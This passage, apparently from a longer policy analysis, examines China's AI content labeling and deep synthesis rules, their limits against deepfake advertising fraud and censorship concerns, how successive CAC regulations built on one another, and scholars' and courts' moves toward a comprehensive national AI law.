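Several of the fakes that caused the most anger in October 2026 already had labels. The video that cloned the actor Wu Yue to sell skin cream was marked as containing AI-generated content, according to CCTV. Shop records list sales of 16,492 units, worth an estimated 1.3 million yuan or more, but not how many buyers had seen the video. Another group of accounts featured "Xiaohai", an invented young man who described his life of poverty to viewers and persuaded them to buy goods. Some older viewers took trains to visit him.

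Zhang Limei (2026) argued in *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, a Workers' Daily opinion piece, that labels had become a pass for fraud. Zhang said that the words "AI-generated" were small, and that some of the people the videos targeted missed or did not understand them. Zhang offered no survey of viewers, but the sales and visits suggest that a label did not protect everyone. Larger letters would help people who overlook the notice, but would do less for those who know that a video involves AI and still believe the story or the endorsement.

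Other sellers avoid labels altogether. Jiang Jing and Gu Yue (2026), in *吴越怒斥AI“盗脸”带货，下一个被偷脸的，未必是明星*, cite a Beijing Evening News report that some makers of AI advertisements attract customers by promising unlabelled work that platforms will not detect. They can produce dozens of advertisements in a night, at a small fraction of the usual cost. Mainstream Chinese video models generally do not allow unauthorised likenesses of celebrities, but CCTV found online shops that would make them to order. This suggests that the controls on well-known tools have moved some of this business elsewhere.

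A label also doesn't show that the person depicted consented. The Shanghai Film Association said in a statement on 20 October that labeling could not replace a person's lawful permission. Judges at the Haidian District court in Beijing reviewed published cases on AI infringement from January 2024 to June 2026 and found that nearly 80% were disputes over people's rights to their likeness. An accurate label would not have settled whether the people in those disputes had agreed to the use of their likeness.

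Wu's proposals in June partly anticipated this problem. The Wu Yue video already had a label, so stricter enforcement of labels would have made little difference, but closer review by the platform might have stopped it. In a campaign against false identities in short videos that began on 30 September, regulators have since told platforms not to relax their review of content just because it has an AI label. Experts consulted by CCTV suggested also checking whether the person shown had authorised the use of their face and the promotion of the product.

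### Unclear duties and the risk of censorship

When the CAC released a draft of the Labeling Measures in 2024, the internet lawyer Ma Ce told Sixth Tone that it did not clearly define which content needed a watermark. Ma also expected creators and platforms to have trouble adding metadata correctly. The national standard has since partly addressed these concerns by setting one format for the metadata. Which content needs a visible label is still open to dispute, because the duty depends on whether the content could confuse the public. Sixth Tone also noted that the draft set no penalties for creators and distributors; the final version refers to other laws instead.

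China's approach to marking content is common. Li Wenlong (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, identifies four ways to authenticate AI content: detecting patterns in it after it is made, comparing it with stored outputs, recording its origin in metadata and adding a watermark. Each has weaknesses, and regulators tend to combine the last two. The Chinese rules require metadata and encourage watermarks, with pattern detection as a fallback for platforms.

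The bans on content raise a more serious objection, because an accurate label is no defence against them. Article 6 forbids unlawful uses, including harming the nation's image and disturbing social order. Article 10 requires providers to look for "negative" information as well as illegal information. The Deep Synthesis Provisions define none of these terms. A provider could therefore block a satirical video in which an official appears to admit a failure, even if the video is accurately labelled. The provider must also review the user's input, so it could refuse the request before generating the video. It would also know who had asked for the video, which might discourage people from trying.

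In the CAC's defence, Article 6 mostly refers to things that higher laws already prohibit, and identity checks can help police trace fraudsters. But the bans in those laws are also broad and no easier for a company to apply than Article 6, and a cautious provider has reason to block more than the law requires.

Article 1 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions gives their aims as promoting "core socialist values", preserving national security and the public interest, and protecting people's lawful rights, so the regulator does not present the rules as consumer protection alone. The head of the CAC's technology bureau stressed a balance between development and security in the labeling system, in an article that Geopolitechs translated as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Neither statement limits what officials may treat as harmful to the nation's image. The search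 found no reply by Wu to the censorship objection. In June 2026 Wu discussed fraud, advertising and personal rights, where the case for intervention is much stronger than for political satire.

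## Whether the two regulations became building blocks for later AI rules

A limited search found no statement by Wu that the two regulations were early, targeted parts of a larger system. Others have made that argument, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was one of the first. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, she called the CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI "the latest brick" in a regulatory structure and said the Deep Synthesis Provisions had laid a solid foundation for them.

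Officials planned a series of rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the plan through government and party documents. In 2017 the State Council set a broad timetable for AI governance up to 2030. In December 2020 a Communist Party outline was the first party document to call specifically for measures on both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

But the Recommendation Provisions grew out of several separate concerns. According to Sheehan, the first was the party's alarm in 2017 at ByteDance's news apps, where algorithms decided what users read. Officials added protections for delivery workers after a public outcry, and clauses on pricing and competition during the 2021 crackdown on large platforms. None of this suggests that officials designed the regulation with chatbots in mind.

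### The 2023 rules on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese officials signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The provisions already covered most generative AI, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft regulation on generative AI on 11 April 2023. Sheehan found that the draft covered almost the same subjects, with more emphasis on text and training data. The final version, the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August. Six other government bodies issued it with the CAC, including the ministries of education and of science and technology.

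The Interim Measures refer to both earlier regulations by name. Article 17 requires providers to file their algorithms under the Recommendation Provisions, and Article 12 requires them to label images and video under the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The draft would have required every company to file its algorithms and report a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. As Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, points out, the final version limits both duties to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Recommendation Provisions already used this test.

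The final version also excludes research and development, as well as services not open to the public, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. A company that builds a chatbot only for its own staff is therefore exempt.

### What later rules took over

The Labeling Measures of 2025 rely on the earlier rules even more heavily. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that they implement labeling duties from three existing regulations, on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI. The Measures use Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions to determine which services must add a visible label, and Article 16 as the basis for the hidden mark, so the CAC could not repeal those Provisions without rewriting parts of the Measures.

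| Rules | Filing | Labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation Provisions (2022) | Create the registry | Make platforms label unmarked synthetic content they discover |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions (2023) | Extend filing to deep synthesis providers and technical supporters | Require technical marks and, where content could mislead, visible labels |
| Interim Measures (2023) | Extend filing to generative AI services that can influence or mobilise the public | Apply the deep synthesis rules to generated images and video |
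| Labeling Measures (2025) | Make providers submit labeling materials when they file | Specify the labels and add duties for platforms and users |

The Interim Measures and the Labeling Measures have no counterpart to the option to turn off recommendations or the protections for gig workers in the Recommendation Provisions. The building-block description fits filing and labeling well, but much of the Recommendation Provisions has remained specific to recommendation and dispatching algorithms.

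Filing and labeling were not entirely new in 2022 either. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University Law School, told Legal Daily in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) that China's reusable regulatory tools came from its experience with social media, online games and e-commerce. The filing test supports Dai's point because its definition was borrowed.

### Sheehan's case for narrow rules

Sheehan's practical reason for starting with narrow rules is that the first one requires an agency to set up a registry, design forms and find staff to read the filings. Once these exist, a later rule on chatbots only has to specify which services must file. Officials also gain experience questioning companies about their algorithms. Sheehan compared the registry to scaffolding that would make each new regulation easier to construct, and expected it to help when China drafted a national AI law. In 2024, Sheehan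 wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the registry had evolved into a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

The record supports the claim about tools better than the claim about experience. If experience made rule-making easier, one might expect each regulation to take less time than the last. The CAC took 81 days to get from draft to adoption for the Recommendation Provisions, 279 for the Deep Synthesis Provisions and 42 for the Interim Measures. The drop to 42 days fits Sheehan's argument, but the earlier rise to 279 does not. ChatGPT may also explain the speed of the Interim Measures, since the Asia Society calls the draft a makeshift effort and says the CAC fast-tracked public comment. Sheehan and Du had doubted in 2022 how well officials understood the technology, but drafting time is a poor measure of that understanding.

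Sheehan also thought that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved on to other uses of AI, because its main expertise is in controlling online content. The registry has a similar limitation. A bank's program for deciding on loans could seriously harm applicants, but the bank would not have to file it unless it could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

### "Small, fast and targeted"

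In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026), who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, defends the same sequence of rules as a model of governance. In Zhang's account, regulators following this "small, fast and targeted" approach respond to problems they can already observe, regulate uses of a technology more than its design, and build each rule on earlier ones. Zhang traces the approach from the Recommendation Provisions to rules issued in 2026 on AI companions and other services that imitate people. The 2026 rules require services to tell users that they are dealing with AI, much as a label does, but they also protect users against emotional dependence, which is a new problem.

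Issuing separate rules as technologies appear means regulators do not have to predict how AI will develop. A single law written in 2021 might barely have covered chatbots, whereas the CAC could write rules for them once they appeared. But people may suffer harm before a rule exists. The Recommendation Provisions took effect about five years after the party's first complaints about ByteDance's apps, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions more than three years after the Zao controversy. The Interim Measures came much faster, taking effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

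Zhang published the article with China Watch, a think tank run by the state newspaper China Daily, and mentions no failures of enforcement in it. Zhang expects China to move beyond narrow rules towards a more comprehensive framework of higher legal rank. According to Geopolitechs, Zhang also led a group of scholars who drafted a proposal for an AI law.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a similar argument about timing in the Legal Daily interview. Zhi said that industries use AI so differently that a law covering everything could end up as empty principles. Zhi wanted legislators first to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing regulation works. Court cases and local legislation could provide some of this knowledge. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the magazine Outlook, likewise describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for later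 rules on AI safety.

### The case for one AI law

A company whose public chatbot also generates videos may have to comply with all four sets of rules. It would file under the first regulation, label its output under the second and the Labeling Measures, and follow the Interim Measures on generative AI as a whole. In October 2026, four institutes at Zhejiang University published a draft AI law that tries to simplify such arrangements. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

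Yu Fei, a vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, made the same case at a conference reported in Beijing News's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026). Yu argued that systematic legislation should set common principles, duties and rules on liability, because scattered rules and inconsistent standards add to companies' costs. Neither report gives a figure for those costs. The agencies could remove some of the duplication without waiting for the legislature, for example by accepting one filing for several purposes.

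They can do less about the two regulations' low legal rank and weak sanctions. Zhi proposed moving algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-ranking legislation when the time is right, to give them more authority. This would fulfil Sheehan's prediction, since a tool from a narrow rule would become part of a law. Legislators would also have to settle the dispute Liu described over whether filing is a licence or merely a record.

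The narrow rules also leave gaps. Zhi named the use and ownership of training data, intellectual property, and the division of liability among developers, providers and users. The Recommendation Provisions forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction, but Yang Meiling and Pan Jing (2025) argue in *短视频沉迷中的智能推荐算法反思与规制* that even here the standards for assigning responsibility are vague and supervision is fragmented. They want a legal definition of addiction and stricter duties for riskier algorithms.

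AI agents add to the difficulty because they carry out tasks as well as produce content. If an agent buys the wrong goods, labels do little to show who authorised the purchase. Li Shuguang, dean of the law school at Tianjin University, called for rules on agents' identity, authorisation, records and control, and for faster work on a basic AI law, as China Science Daily reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026).

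Support for legislation dates back to at least 2024. That year, the editors of a Chinese university journal wrote in their introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a collection of essays by legal scholars, that most academics wanted faster work on an AI law, but that its aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute.

An essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), warns against regulating AI early, strictly and all at once. It argues that lists of possible risks treat very different systems alike, and that systems should instead be regulated according to whether their power to act matches their intelligence and their task. A law with separate duties for different uses could avoid much of this objection.

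### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

Chinese courts have had to decide AI-related cases without a dedicated AI law. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, reported in June that a growing number of disputes had strengthened demands for a comprehensive framework. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how to handle such disputes. According to *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, a blog post by DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection, the document has 24 articles and is a policy opinion, not a judicial interpretation. The court normally uses judicial interpretations to issue binding rules on applying the law.

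Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, explained the opinion in a China Daily interview, *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Anyone who uses a person's face, voice or name to create a digital avatar needs that person's authorisation. A court can order someone to stop an infringement that is under way or about to happen, so a victim need not wait for a full trial while a video spreads. The order must not go further than necessary.

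An actor can therefore take action against a fake even if it is correctly labelled. But at least in Shen's account, the opinion does not require platforms to check for permission in advance, and the actor still has to find the video and go to court.

Shen also said that liability depends on fault, so a platform that was not at fault would owe the victim no compensation. This is meant to protect companies from excessive legal risk. For court orders against infringement, the opinion builds on the Civil Code, which provided for them before either regulation existed. Chinese AI law has therefore also grown through general private law, not only through the series of CAC rules that Sheehan and Zhang Linghan describe.

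### The national AI law in late 2026

The State Council announced within months of ChatGPT's release that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) noted. More than three years later, the work was still at an early stage. In a legislative plan published on 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. The National People's Congress Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. Legal Daily reported that the committee told the relevant bodies to research and draft such legislation, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allowed. Zhi described this as a preparatory listing, and the committee's plan set no date for a vote.

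Officials still spoke of the law as future work in November. Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice said China should advance AI-related legislation, according to Beijing News in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026). Liu Taizong, who directs the economic crime department of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, spoke at an internet conference in Wuzhen that month. In China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026), he said prosecutors would work with legislative and administrative bodies to develop legal frameworks "such as the AI law".
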